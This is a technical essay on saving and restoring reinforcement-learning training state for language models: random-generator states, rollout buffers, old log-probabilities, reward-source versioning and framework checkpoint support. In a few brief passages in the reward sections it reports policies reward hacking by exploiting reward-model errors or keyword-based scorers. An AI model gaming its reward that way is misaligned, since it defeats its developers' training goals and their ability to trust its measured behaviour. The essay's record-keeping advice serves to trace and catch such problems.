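A reinforcement-learning run uses several random number generators. Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch's CPU code each have one, and so does every GPU. PyTorch's *GlobalRNGState* saves all of these for the process that calls it, but it doesn't cover any private generator the data loader may use for shuffling. The software that generates rollouts also needs random numbers to select tokens. It often runs in separate processes on other machines, so the trainer's checkpoint can easily omit its generator, even though that generator affects the rollouts most directly.

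A run that sets its original seed again when it restarts repeats the random numbers it has already used. A user of the Lightning training library describes this mistake in *Resuming from checkpoint gives different results*. Suppose a sampler picks prompts at random and the run restarts after step 500. Step 501 then gets the prompts of step 1, and step 502 those of step 2. The responses will usually differ, because the policy has changed, but the same random numbers select their tokens. One replay may do little harm, but a run that restarts every day would train on the same random sequence from the beginning each day.

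An equivalent resume only needs random numbers that the run hasn't used before, so the software can calculate a new seed from the original seed and the current step instead of saving generator states. An exact resume needs the state of every generator, restored at the right moment. In *Save random generator states and resume training for DDP*, a PyTorch user saved four states for each rank and reloaded them at the start of the new job, yet the training curve still differed. A reply suggested that other code had drawn random numbers between the reload and the first shuffle, which would have shifted every later draw. The user doubted this because they believed the shuffle had its own seed. Reloading the states just before training continues would at least rule out that cause.

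Resuming a run on more GPUs causes a different problem, because Hugging Face's Accelerate library saves one file of random number generator states per rank. If a run moves from 8 GPUs to 16, ranks 8 to 15 have no file to load. According to a note in the source code of OpenTau, a training library, Accelerate only logs a low-priority message and continues. The new ranks keep whatever state they started with, which can be the same on all of them. If two ranks in the same state generate responses to the same prompt, they may produce identical text, so a group of 16 rollouts could contain far fewer than 16 different ones. OpenTau fixes this by giving each new rank its own seed, calculated from the run's main seed, and doesn't change the restored ranks.

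This makes an equivalent resume possible but not an exact one, because the larger number of ranks also divides the batch differently. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer* stores the number of ranks with the generator states, so a restart can detect the change.

### What a buffer entry must carry

The term *replay buffer* refers to several kinds of storage. OpenDILab's trainer fills its buffer with the current batch, trains on that batch and empties the buffer before saving, so there are no rollouts to include in the checkpoint. *Motif 3* describes a buffer of rollouts waiting for an asynchronous trainer. Yoo and colleagues keep rollouts after their first use so that later updates can reuse them. In the last two designs, a checkpoint must contain the following for each rollout.

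| Stored item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response tokens | calculating the current policy's probabilities |
| Log-probability of each token at generation | correcting for changes in the policy since then |
| Policy version, for each token or segment | enforcing age limits |
| Reward | calculating the advantage |
| Group membership, or the finished advantage | comparing with other responses to the same prompt |
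| Version of the reward source | tracing what shaped the update |

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. Software uses logarithms because the product of thousands of small probabilities is too small for a computer to represent. A replay buffer entry should contain token numbers rather than only text, since converting text back into tokens can split it in different places, and the stored log-probabilities would then no longer match the tokens. If the policy used tools, the entry must also mark which tokens the policy wrote and which came from a tool.

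Some designs must store the advantage in its own field. Yoo and colleagues store rollouts individually, without the rest of their group, and note that refreshing an advantage would require regenerating the whole group. In Xu and Ding's method, the advantage depends on the estimate v at the time, which later responses overwrite. Motif 3's buffer also records the update for which each rollout is intended.

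### Why newer weights give the wrong probabilities

Training aims to improve the average result of the current policy, but the rollouts in the buffer come from older versions. As before, π(y|x) is the current policy's probability of response y. Write μ(y|x) for its probability under the policy that generated it, and A(y) for the advantage. The average that training needs is

Σ π(y|x) × A(y) = Σ μ(y|x) × [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] × A(y),

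with both sums over all responses. The right-hand side is an average over responses from the older policy, with each one multiplied by π/μ, the *importance ratio*. In practice the software usually calculates a ratio for each token. *DORA* (2026), an asynchronous training system, uses the version that generated each rollout as the denominator.

Suppose the older policy chose a token with probability 0.1 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.3. The token appears in about 10 of every 100 old samples, and the ratio of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 makes those 10 count as 30, matching the current policy's rate. If a restart loses the old log-probabilities and recalculates them with the newest weights, the ratio becomes 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and the 10 samples count as only 10.

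Losing the old values also disables the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. If the token has a positive advantage, its true ratio of 3 is above a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient to raise its probability further. With a false ratio of 1, the optimizer does raise it. The error is greatest for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most, and the logged ratios would be close to 1, as if all the data were fresh.

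Even with the correct old weights, recalculation may not recover the original probabilities. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the generating probability with each rollout because training and generation software can compute different probabilities from the same weights. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer corrects for this difference by default. It also makes only one update per batch by default, so the weights being trained are the same as those that generated the batch, and the probability ratio corrects only for the software difference. Recalculation is safe only when the weights are the same and both programs compute the same probabilities from them.

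Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, divide the ratio into two parts, one for the software and one for the age of the rollout:

current / generated = (old weights in the training software / generated) × (current / old weights in the training software).

A token might have a probability of 0.20 in the generation software, 0.22 in the training software with the same old weights, and 0.33 under the current policy. The total ratio of 1.65 is then the product of 1.1, from the difference in software, and 1.5, from the change in weights. The two factors need different limits. A large software discrepancy in either direction suggests a numerical fault, so some methods ignore tokens whose first factor is far from 1. The limit on the second factor depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative, as in PPO.

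The middle value, 0.22, is often missing because the trainer has overwritten the old weights by the time the rollout arrives. If the software substitutes the current policy, the factors become 1.65 and 1. The trainer may then ignore the token because the software mismatch, which was only 10%, looks like a serious numerical fault. The policy also appears not to have moved. Guan and colleagues prove that a common remedy, interpolating between the generated and current probabilities, only shifts the limits on the total ratio and doesn't recover the missing value.

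They describe three exact solutions. The software can keep old weights and reload them when needed, in which case the checkpoint must include every version that a waiting rollout still depends on. It can run a separate model to calculate the old probabilities, and the checkpoint must then include that model too. Or it can interrupt generation before each update and calculate the values while the old weights are still in memory. The buffer then needs only one more number per token, but generation has to pause regularly. Guan and colleagues chose a less demanding approximation that replaces the old policy with a moving average of past weights. That average depends on the whole run and can't be rebuilt from the latest weights, so it adds another full set of weights to the checkpoint.

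### Partial rollouts and replay

Synchronous training normally leaves no unfinished responses between steps, but some recent methods do. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes how the developers of the Kimi language models split long responses across several iterations, even though training and generation still took turns. *CoPRIS* (Qu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fixed number of rollouts in progress, stops generation once enough have finished for an update, and continues the rest in a later round. For each continued response, it joins the log-probabilities saved from the earlier stage to those from the current one. A checkpoint between two updates therefore has to include half-written responses and their log-probabilities. Li and colleagues list two similar systems: APRIL, which keeps slow responses for later iterations, and AReaL, whose trainer accepts responses written by several policy versions.

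Replay methods keep finished rollouts for reuse. Yoo and colleagues' buffer removes any rollout more than 10 steps old and normally holds at most about 10,000. Every update uses all the fresh rollouts and adds half as many from the buffer. The buffer sampling favors rollouts with large advantages, such as the one right answer in a group of wrong ones. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.6 points for the two smaller models and 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

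Losing this buffer would do limited, temporary damage. The first batch after the restart would be a third smaller than usual, and the buffer would need about 10 steps to regain its normal mix of ages. The restarted run must also skip the warm-up, an initial period without replay, because repeating it would stop replay for longer.

A store that turns over more slowly is harder to replace. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) saves correct responses to each prompt. When every new attempt at a prompt fails, the method replaces one with a saved response, so the group has mixed rewards and the policy can learn from it. The saved responses matter most for prompts that the policy rarely solves, which are also the prompts where a new correct response would take longest to appear.

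### Save, drain or discard

If a run has rollouts waiting or in progress, the developer can save them, let them finish before saving the checkpoint, or discard them and generate new ones after a restart.

Storage is rarely a good reason not to save them. A token number and a log-probability take 4 bytes each, so 4,096 responses of 8,000 tokens need

4,096 × 8,000 × 8 bytes ≈ 262 MB.

For a policy with 70 billion parameters trained with Adam, the checkpoint already contains a full-precision copy of the weights and two moments, at 4 bytes each per parameter. Together they take 840 GB, about 3,200 times as much as the 262 MB of rollouts. Storing a 4-byte policy version with every token would increase the rollouts to 393 MB, and storing one per segment would add almost nothing. Keeping old weights to recalculate probabilities takes much more space. Each old version takes 140 GB at about 2 bytes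 per parameter, the figure verl's documentation gives for 16-bit weights.

The estimate assumes that the buffer stores only the probability of the chosen token. Some runs also train the policy to match another model's probabilities for every possible token. Storing those probabilities for the same 4,096 responses would take about 13 TB, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4 bytes per probability. *DeepSeek-V4* calls storing such data prohibitive even on disk. DeepSeek's system keeps a compact intermediate result from the other model and reconstructs the probabilities during training.

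Draining, which TeleChat's developers chose, brings back the idle time that asynchronous training is meant to avoid. It also leaves more finished rollouts than usual waiting for the trainer. If a run like PipelineRL's, with about three updates' worth of rollouts in progress, drained completely, the last third would wait for two updates before the trainer reached them. A system with a one-update age limit like Motif 3's would discard that third, which would be the slowest rollouts to finish if the trainer takes them in the order they finished.

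Discarding unfinished responses biases the batch towards short ones, as DeepSeek's report warns. Suppose half of a policy's responses take 2 minutes and half take 20, and the machines fail 10 minutes after a batch begins. Only the short responses have finished. If the system keeps them and regenerates the others from scratch, half of the new attempts will be short, so short responses will make up 75% of the batch instead of 50%. A second failure, 10 minutes into the new attempts, would raise the share to 87.5%.

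The distortion comes from keeping finished responses while discarding unfinished ones. A synchronous run can avoid it by returning to its last checkpoint and repeating the entire step, which discards both. An asynchronous run can't do this as easily, because by the time of the checkpoint the trainer may already have used the short responses that started alongside the unfinished long ones.

Regenerating with the original random seed would also remove the bias, as DeepSeek's report points out, because every response would come out the same as before. This works only if the generation software is fully deterministic, and it repeats work already done. *RLBoost* (2025) measured the time lost to repeated work by shutting down three of six generation instances partway through a step. When the shutdown came after 100 seconds, moving the partial responses to healthy instances added 33% less time than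 restarting them. At 200 seconds, when the responses were longer, it added 76% less. Agents that use tools need more than the saved tokens to continue, because the files and programs they were working with must also be preserved. DeepSeek's system keeps a log of every command and its result for this purpose.

Saving everything is usually the best choice, but all the parts must come from the same point in training. This takes coordination when the trainer and the buffer run in separate processes. If the system copies the buffer before update 500 and the weights after it, the restarted run will train on that update's rollouts again. If it copies the buffer after update 501 has taken its batch but keeps the weights from update 500, the restarted run will never learn from that batch.

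The prompt position has to match as well. The sampler counts a prompt as taken when generation starts, so if the position survives a crash but the responses in progress don't, the run skips their prompts. With 3,000 responses in progress and 16 per prompt, it would skip about 190 prompts. Long responses stay in progress longer, so the skipped prompts would tend to be those that need long answers.

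## State in the reward: which reward model scored which sample

The rollouts in a restored buffer already have scores, and the run will score new ones after the restart. The reward source often runs outside the trainer, in another process or behind a web service, and the trainer receives only the scores. A checkpoint can therefore restore everything else correctly without recording where the rewards came from.

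### Why this omission is hard to repair

A run can recover if its checkpoint omits Adam's averages, which settle again within about 1,000 steps, or the rollout buffer, which refills. But if the reward source changes, every later update trains the policy toward a different goal.

If a restart loads a different reward model, training continues because the software accepts any number as a reward. With GRPO, the usual statistics may also look normal, because normalization gives every group with mixed rewards a mean advantage of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whichever model scored it. The average raw reward may jump at the restart, but it won't if the new model ranks samples differently while giving a similar average score.

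The policy's weights don't reveal what rewarded them either. Suppose training fully maximizes a reward r₁ minus the KL penalty, and the developers then switch to a reward r₂ and train to the optimum again. If the reference policy ρ stays the same, the result is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r₂ / β),

which doesn't depend on r₁ at all. If they reset the reference policy at the switch, the result is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp[(r₁ + r₂) / β].

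Someone with π, ρ and β could work out the sum of the two rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, but not the individual rewards. Using the rewards in the opposite order would have produced the same policy. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so even the sum would be approximate. A developer who wants to trace a model's odd habit to a reward, as OpenAI did with its models' references to goblins, needs records made during training.

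### What identifies a reward source

A reward model's name isn't enough to identify which model scored a sample. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer, in *grpo_trainer.py*, accepts a model name, a loaded model or a function as the reward source. Given a name, it loads whatever model the name currently refers to, unless the settings specify a revision. Its logs label each reward with the function's name or the last part of the model's name. Two models called lab-a/reward-model and lab-b/reward-model would therefore share a label, and a function keeps its label when someone edits its code.

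A full record covers everything that could change the score of a given rollout.

| Part of the reward source | What to record |
|---|---|
| Reward model or judge | hash of the weights |
| Conversion of text into tokens | hashes of the tokenizer and chat template |
| Instructions to a judge | full prompt or rubric, and sampling settings |
| Checking code | code version, dependencies, time and memory limits |
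| Combination of several rewards | formula and weights |
| Normalization | method and any stored statistics |
| Input | which parts of the rollout the scorer receives |

A reward model can give different scores even when the hash of its weights, a digital fingerprint of the file, stays the same. If the developer doesn't supply a tokenizer, Hugging Face's trainer loads one separately, by the reward model's name. The model gives its score at the last token that isn't padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. If the model and the tokenizer use different padding tokens, the score can come from the wrong position. The chat template, which turns a conversation into one text with markers for each speaker, can also differ between programs. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning on small clusters, Verma (2026) therefore hashes the template as the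 software renders it.

The result of a code check depends on the machine that runs it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a failed check can reflect missing software, a resource limit or an unavailable service instead of a wrong answer. Suppose a coding task allows ten seconds for its tests and correct solutions take eight. If the run resumes with the same code on machines half as fast, those solutions take sixteen seconds and receive no reward.

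The formula that combines several rewards matters as much as the rewards themselves. Verma trained a search agent with one score for overlap with the correct answer, called F1, and auxiliary scores for qualities such as support from the retrieved documents. When the reward was a simple weighted sum, the auxiliary scores improved while accuracy fell. Verma then used

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of auxiliary scores),

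where the sigmoid is a function that rises from 0.5 to about 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. Take a wrong answer with an F1 of 0 and auxiliary scores that total 0.4. An unweighted sum gives it 0.4 and Verma's formula gives it nothing. A perfect answer with the same auxiliary scores gets 1.4 from the sum and about 1.29 from the formula. The individual scores are identical in both cases, so a log of those scores alone wouldn't show which reward the policy had learned from.

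An added reward can help or harm depending on what scores it. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which a reward for visual evidence made reward hacking worse when a keyword check scored it, while a similar reward helped when a model that could interpret images scored it.

Normalization happens after scoring, but it also changes the advantages the policy learns from. Hugging Face's trainer can divide each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by nothing. For a group with two right and two wrong answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of ±1, and not dividing gives ±0.5. If only 10% of the answers in the whole batch are right, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives about ±1.67.

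The scorer may also receive only part of a rollout. In verl, according to Verma, the reward function often receives just the response text and the correct answer. To score tool use, it has to parse the tool calls and their results from the text, so a change to the parser can change the reward even if the scoring rules stay the same. Verma's logs therefore include a parser version as well as a reward version. A record of the scorer's input would also show whether it included the policy's reasoning, which Anthropic once exposed to reward code.

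### Judges behind an outside service

Some developers use a commercial model as a judge through an API. They can't hash its weights, the same name may later refer to a newer version, and the provider may withdraw the model.

The service around the weights can change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights but different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect certain cybersecurity requests, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 did worse on a test about figures from biology papers because its classifiers flagged the images. Anthropic published the card on June 9, 2026, and by June 11 it had changed the safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models so that an Opus model answers those too. If a developer had been using Fable 5 to grade code for training language models, a different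 model could have started grading some of it that week under the same name.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Anthropic warned that its new scores on a finance test weren't directly comparable with earlier ones because the earlier grader was more lenient. In GRPO, lowering every score by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, but a stricter pass mark can change them. For example, if a lenient judge passes all four responses to a prompt, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them, but if a stricter judge passes only two, the policy starts learning from that prompt.

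For each score from an outside judge, the developer can save the judge's full reply, the exact model identifier that the service returns, the time and the prompt version. To detect unannounced changes, the developer can also have the judge rescore a fixed set of old rollouts. Suppose the set contains 1,000 rollouts and the judge normally repeats its original verdict 97% of the time. Each check should find about 30 mismatches, give or take about 5. If a check after a restart finds 80, the judge has almost certainly changed. The check would miss a change that affects only kinds of response missing from the set.

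If the provider withdraws the judge, the run can still use its saved scores, but new rollouts need a new judge. The developers can no longer resume the original run under either the exact or the equivalent standard. They can only start a new stage and record the change. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem if the developers keep a copy.

### Rewards that depend on training progress

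Some reward functions are supposed to change during training. Hugging Face's trainer passes its current state, which includes the step count, to reward functions. A developer could use the count to phase in a penalty for long responses over the first 1,000 steps:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × (step / 1,000) × (response length / length limit).

At step 600, a right answer that uses half the allowed length gets 0.85, and one that uses a tenth of it gets 0.97. If a restart sets the step count to zero, both get 1. The policy would then learn nothing from a group where every answer is right, because only the length penalty makes those scores differ. To make a run traceable, the developer should store each score with the step used to calculate it. In an asynchronous run, that step can be several steps before the update that uses the rollout.

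The step count isn't always enough to reconstruct such a reward. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes Co-Rewarding, a method for training on questions without known answers. It uses a teacher, a second set of weights that slowly follows the policy:

new teacher = a × old teacher + (1 − a) × policy.

The teacher answers each question several times, and the policy earns a reward of 1 for any response that matches the teacher's most common answer. Because the teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, the reward source changes at every step and depends on all earlier policies. With a decay factor of 0.99, policies at least 100 steps old contribute about 37% of the average.

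Suppose the checkpoint omits the teacher, and the restart replaces it with a copy of the current policy. On some question, the teacher's most common answer was 12, while the policy's is 15. The restart changes the rewarded answer from 12 to 15, so the policy now learns to repeat the answer it already gives most often. If the coefficient a also varies during training, a restart needs its schedule too.

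### Reward models that change during training

Developers often retrain a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a fixed reward model learns from one set of responses, while reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses unlike them. The policy can then exploit errors in the reward model that the original data didn't reveal.

Early projects retrained the reward model between rounds of training. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, went through five successive versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people compared responses from recent versions to provide new data for the reward models. When the reward model changes only between rounds, it is fairly easy to record which one each round used.

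Some recent methods change the scorer during a run, so the checkpoint must also save the scorer's state. In *ARCO* (2026), the policy generates a batch of episodes, a second model writes a rubric and a score for each active step, and both models then learn from that batch. Each model has its own frozen reference model for a KL penalty. The checkpoint needs the weights and optimizer state of both the policy and the second model, and a way to find both reference models.

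A reward model's instructions can change along with its weights. *DCRL* (2026) starts with a copy of the policy as its reward model and gives it a rubric with several layers. One layer changes after every epoch, depending on the policy's accuracy and average advantage. A hash of the reward model's weights wouldn't identify the rubric it was using.

A step count may not even show which model was being trained. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a model that writes rubrics. It switches to the rubric model when rewards have stayed saturated, and back to the policy when the rubric model stops improving. The switching thresholds also change during the run. Resuming the run exactly requires the current phase, the thresholds, and the stored examples of failed rubrics that the rubric model will learn from.

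*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model during the run and also gives it information from the policy. A simpler version, which retrained only the reward model's final layer on the original model's scores, improved little on ordinary training, but the full method did consistently better. Because the full method's score depends partly on the policy, the same text could get a different score under a different policy version, even with identical reward-model weights. The record of each score would therefore need the version numbers of both the policy and the reward model.

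Updating the reward model frequently doesn't guarantee a better reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the policy and its evaluator can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite research on repeated training rounds, where refreshing the reward model could help, but recovery also depended on how developers handled the policy and its training history. The latest reward model may therefore explain little of a policy's behavior, and a developer would need the whole sequence of versions.

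### A version for every sample

Suppose a run of 1,000 updates uses version 1 of a reward model through step 400 and version 2 from step 401. Each update uses 1,000 rollouts, 200 scored during the current step and 200 during each of the previous four. Around the switch, the updates mix scores from the two versions as follows.

| Update | Rollouts scored by version 1 | Rollouts scored by version 2 |
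|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 401 | 800 | 200 |
| 402 | 600 | 400 |
| 403 | 400 | 600 |
| 404 | 200 | 800 |
| 405 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the developers record only the reward model version named in the launch configuration, they will attribute the scores of all one million rollouts to version 1, although version 2 scored 598,000 of them.

Recording the reward model version in each checkpoint is better, but still inaccurate. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the one at step 400 lists version 1 and the one at step 500 lists version 2. Someone who assigns every rollout in between to version 2 gets 2,000 wrong. If the switch had come after step 450 instead of step 400, the two checkpoints would list the same versions, but 52,000 rollouts would be wrong. Logging the active version at every update would show when the switch happened, but anyone relying on that log would still misattribute the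 2,000 older rollouts that the trainer used after the switch.

Those 2,000 rollouts are 0.2% of the run, but they are in the updates that someone investigating the switch would examine. If the policy's behavior changes at update 402, the update log lists version 2, although version 1 scored 60% of the rollouts in that update. More frequent switches would cause more errors. With this run's delays, the log would be wrong for 20% of rollouts if the reward model changed every ten steps, and for 80% if it changed every step, as in ARCO.

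Storing the reward model's version number with each rollout avoids these errors and also makes it possible to detect when a version switch has split a GRPO group. Suppose version 2 scores every response 2 points higher than version 1 does, and the software scores responses as they finish. Four equally good responses to one prompt get 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, because two finished after the switch. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the early responses get an advantage of −1 and the late ones +1. Long responses tend to finish later, so the policy learns to write longer ones, although neither version gives longer responses higher scores. The software can prevent this by scoring each group with a single version.

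Another solution is to rescore stored rollouts whenever the reward model changes. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes PEBBLE, a 2021 method that does this. Rescoring applies the new reward without generating the rollouts again. The record must then identify the reward model version that produced the score the trainer used, which may not be the first version that scored the sample. A resumed run must also follow the original run's rule on rescoring. If the original run would have kept its old scores, rescoring the buffer after a restart changes the next update.

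Version numbers take little space. The full description of each reward source can go in a separate file, with an 8-byte number stored per rollout, or 8 MB for the million rollouts in the example. Verma's proposed log has one line per rollout, with the step, a hash of the prompt, the response, the total reward, its components, and the reward and parser versions. If the volume is too high, Verma suggests logging only a sample of the training rollouts. Keeping the short fields for every rollout and the text for only a sample would be better for tracing, although nobody could later rescore the rollouts whose text wasn't saved.

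Such a log also helps when someone finds a fault in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a correction to the reward could trigger a recheck of the affected rollouts and checkpoints before training continues. In the example, a fault in version 2 can't have affected the checkpoint at step 400. A fault in version 1 directly influenced updates through step 404, and its effects carry over to every later checkpoint.

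### Reward Reports, manifests and registries

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that explains why developers changed a reward, which a version number doesn't do. A Reward Report's six sections cover basic details about the system, its purpose, the people it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. The report records the dates when a reward function was active, how developers scaled and combined its terms, and how often they retrained each component. A changelog explains each revision. One example in the paper covers BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback.

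Reward Reports describe a system as a whole, mainly for the people who use or oversee it. Their dates can't show which rollouts the software scored before a change and used after it, so a developer would need both a Reward Report and a log of individual rollouts.

Verma recommends storing a manifest with every checkpoint, a short file that includes hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and evaluation script. The example manifest has no field for the reward version, which appears only in the rollout log, so someone who received the checkpoint without the log couldn't identify the reward source.

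*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, links such manifests through a registry that catalogs saved models and how they were made. Users can trace a benchmark score to the exact checkpoint and then to earlier stages of training. The stages it lists are continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, weight conversion, deployment and evaluation. To cover reinforcement learning, the registry would also need entries for reward models, and a single checkpoint might have to link to hundreds of them. Zhang and colleagues still list a unified record of rollouts, evaluator outputs, model versions and configuration changes as a direction for future research.

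Developers can also sign a manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has altered the manifest since. The signature doesn't show that the manifest was correct when it was signed, which is much harder to prove.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially misstated how one test was graded. The test, BenchCAD, asks a model to write code that reproduces a three-dimensional object from images. The card said Anthropic had changed the grading to accept "raw shapes", an alternative form of output that could represent the same geometry. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected the card because the runs behind the published scores hadn't yet included that change. The scores stayed the same, including 0.384 for Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected the new grading to make a negligible difference.

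The error concerned an evaluation and probably had no practical effect, but someone could make the same mistake in a training record by describing the current scoring code instead of the version that ran. A signature on the original card would have been valid despite the error. If the grading program had written a hash of its own code into each result, Anthropic could have compared that hash with the revised grader's before publication.

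## What training frameworks save, and the resume failures users have reported

Most developers rely on a training framework to save checkpoints, and a resumed run can restore only what the framework saved. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models and found a way to recover training state in all of them except DeepSpeed-Chat. They warn that their comparison shows only whether a framework has such a mechanism, not how complete it is. To find out what a framework restores, a developer has to check each item in its checkpoints.

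### Seven frameworks compared

The table below draws on verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training*, AReaL's *Checkpointing*, OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing*, Prime Intellect's prime-rl documentation, RLinf's *Checkpoint Resume*, NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. "Docs" means the documentation lists the item as saved. "Code" means only the source code, or developers' discussion of it, suggests the item is saved. A dash means the item was not found in either, though the software may still save it.

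| Framework | Optimizer | Schedule | RNG state | Prompt position | KL controller | Buffer | Reward-source version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | docs | docs | docs | code | – | – | – |
| AReaL | docs | docs | docs | docs | – | – | – |
| OpenRLHF | docs | docs | – | docs | – | – | – |
| prime-rl | docs | docs | – | docs (a count) | – | – | – |
| RLinf | docs | docs | docs | docs (one of two layouts) | – | – | – |
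| NeMo RL | – | – | – | code | constant β | – | – |
| TRL | code | code | code | code | constant β | – | – |

The evidence that NeMo RL can save its place in the prompt data is an example that uses PyTorch's Stateful DataLoader, which has that ability. TRL's GRPO trainer inherits its checkpointing from the Trainer class in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which saves the states of the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and random-number generators. After a restart, Trainer returns to its place in the data by skipping the batches it has already used.

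The first four items also matter in supervised training, and most of the frameworks cover them. The last three matter mainly in reinforcement learning, and none of the seven frameworks lists any of them as saved. Many runs, such as synchronous runs with a constant β and a frozen reward model, can resume without them.

AReaL trains asynchronously. Its recovery checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state and a folder of six small files, which cover the step count, the data loader, the checkpoint itself and three helper components. None of these files stores rollouts, so after a crash the restarted run either regenerates the lost responses or skips their prompts, depending on how the data loader counted those prompts.

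In prime-rl, the trainer and the orchestrator write separate checkpoints. The orchestrator's checkpoint contains counts of the steps, tokens, samples and problems so far. When resuming a run that discards some prompts, the problem count is useful if it includes the discarded ones, but it is sufficient only if the orchestrator can also recreate the order of the problems.

Some NeMo RL runs would need to save more than a single count. In NVIDIA's example, one dataset has four prompts and another has eight, and each step takes two prompts from each. After three steps, the run is halfway through its second pass over the small dataset and three quarters of the way through its first pass over the large one, so each dataset's loader needs its own saved position. NeMo RL also lets a custom loader choose prompts based on recorded rewards, and a run that does this would have to save those rewards too.

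Some general reinforcement-learning software can save more. According to *Checkpointing*, TorchRL, PyTorch's own reinforcement-learning library, can save a replay buffer along with its next write position and sampling priorities. In asynchronous runs, its trainer pauses data collection while it writes the checkpoint, so that all the parts come from the same moment. The trainer restores the random-number generators last, so that loading the other components can't use up random numbers. Developers can also register other objects under any name, which would be a simple way to add a KL controller or a reward version.

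TorchRL doesn't save everything either. In its documentation's example, a run stops five steps into an episode. When the run resumes, the step total is restored to 5, but the environment starts a new episode. According to the documentation, restoring the random-number generators also doesn't guarantee the same trajectories, because environments and worker processes have their own generators.

According to ChatLearn's *Resuming and Fault Tolerance*, the policy and critic load their latest checkpoints on a restart, while the reference policy and reward model load the files named in the configuration. This is correct if the reference policy and reward model have stayed frozen. If the developers replaced the reference policy or retrained the reward model during the run, they must update the configuration before restarting, or the originals will be loaded.

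verl offers a practical way to fill such gaps. It can run a developer's own code after each save and pass that code the step number and the checkpoint's location. The code could add the current β, the number of prompts drawn and a hash of the reward model. If verl is writing the checkpoint in the background, the code may run before the files are complete, so it shouldn't treat the checkpoint as finished. For models trained with NVIDIA's Megatron software, verl also writes a manifest as the last file of each save. The manifest lists each saved part with its location and format, and its presence shows that the save finished. It has no field for the reward source.

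### Export and recovery checkpoints in practice

AReaL uses separate components for the two kinds of checkpoint. Its *Saver* exports the weights in Hugging Face's standard format, for evaluation or publication, and creates a new directory each time. Its *RecoverHandler* saves the full training state in a format divided among the GPUs. Each recovery save overwrites the previous one to conserve disk space, so a run has only one recovery checkpoint at any time.

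This design works well after a machine failure, when developers want the newest checkpoint, but badly when the fault is in the training itself. Suppose a run saves a recovery checkpoint and an export every 100 steps, an error in the reward code begins at step 450, and the developers notice it at step 620. The only remaining recovery checkpoint is from step 600 and includes 150 updates based on wrong rewards. The export from step 400 predates the error, but it has no optimizer state, generator states or data position. The developers can start a new run from those weights, but they can't resume the old run from before the error.

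Other frameworks let developers keep some earlier checkpoints. OpenRLHF limits the number or total size of its checkpoints and deletes the oldest first. TorchRL can keep the latest few and the one with the best score on a chosen metric. prime-rl can keep the latest few and also permanently keep checkpoints saved at a fixed interval. Keeping permanent checkpoints at wide intervals is practical even for large models. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained with Adam needs about 840 GB per checkpoint, so a 10,000-step run would need 84 TB to keep one every 100 steps, or 8.4 TB to keep one every 1,000 steps.

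Adapter training makes checkpoints small enough to keep a full history of them. For a 27-billion-parameter model, verl reports that saving only the adapter reduces the weights in a checkpoint from about 54 GiB to 150 MiB. Adam's two moments would add roughly 600 MiB, assuming 2 bytes per parameter for the weights and 8 for the two moments together. A hundred such checkpoints would fit in about 75 GiB, although using them would also require the original base model.

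Zhang and colleagues call for version histories that link each change in a training process to the evidence for it and to its later effects, so that developers can return to a consistent configuration when performance gets worse. Their concern is systems in which models help improve their own training, where a faulty change could carry over into every later generation. Returning to an earlier configuration also requires a saved copy of the complete training state. In the AReaL example, developers could use a log of changes to identify step 449 as the last good update, but they would have no complete training state from before the error to restore.

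Developers may also have no recovery checkpoint, because several systems don't save one unless the user enables it. By default, AReaL turns recovery off and prime-rl writes no checkpoints. Fireworks AI, which offers reinforcement learning as a hosted service, saves a resumable state only at the end of a successful run, unless the user sets an interval. Its snapshots for generating text contain only weights. OpenRLHF has an option that saves disk space by keeping only exported models, and its documentation warns that training progress is then unrecoverable. In each case, the developer could find recent model files after a crash and still be unable to resume.

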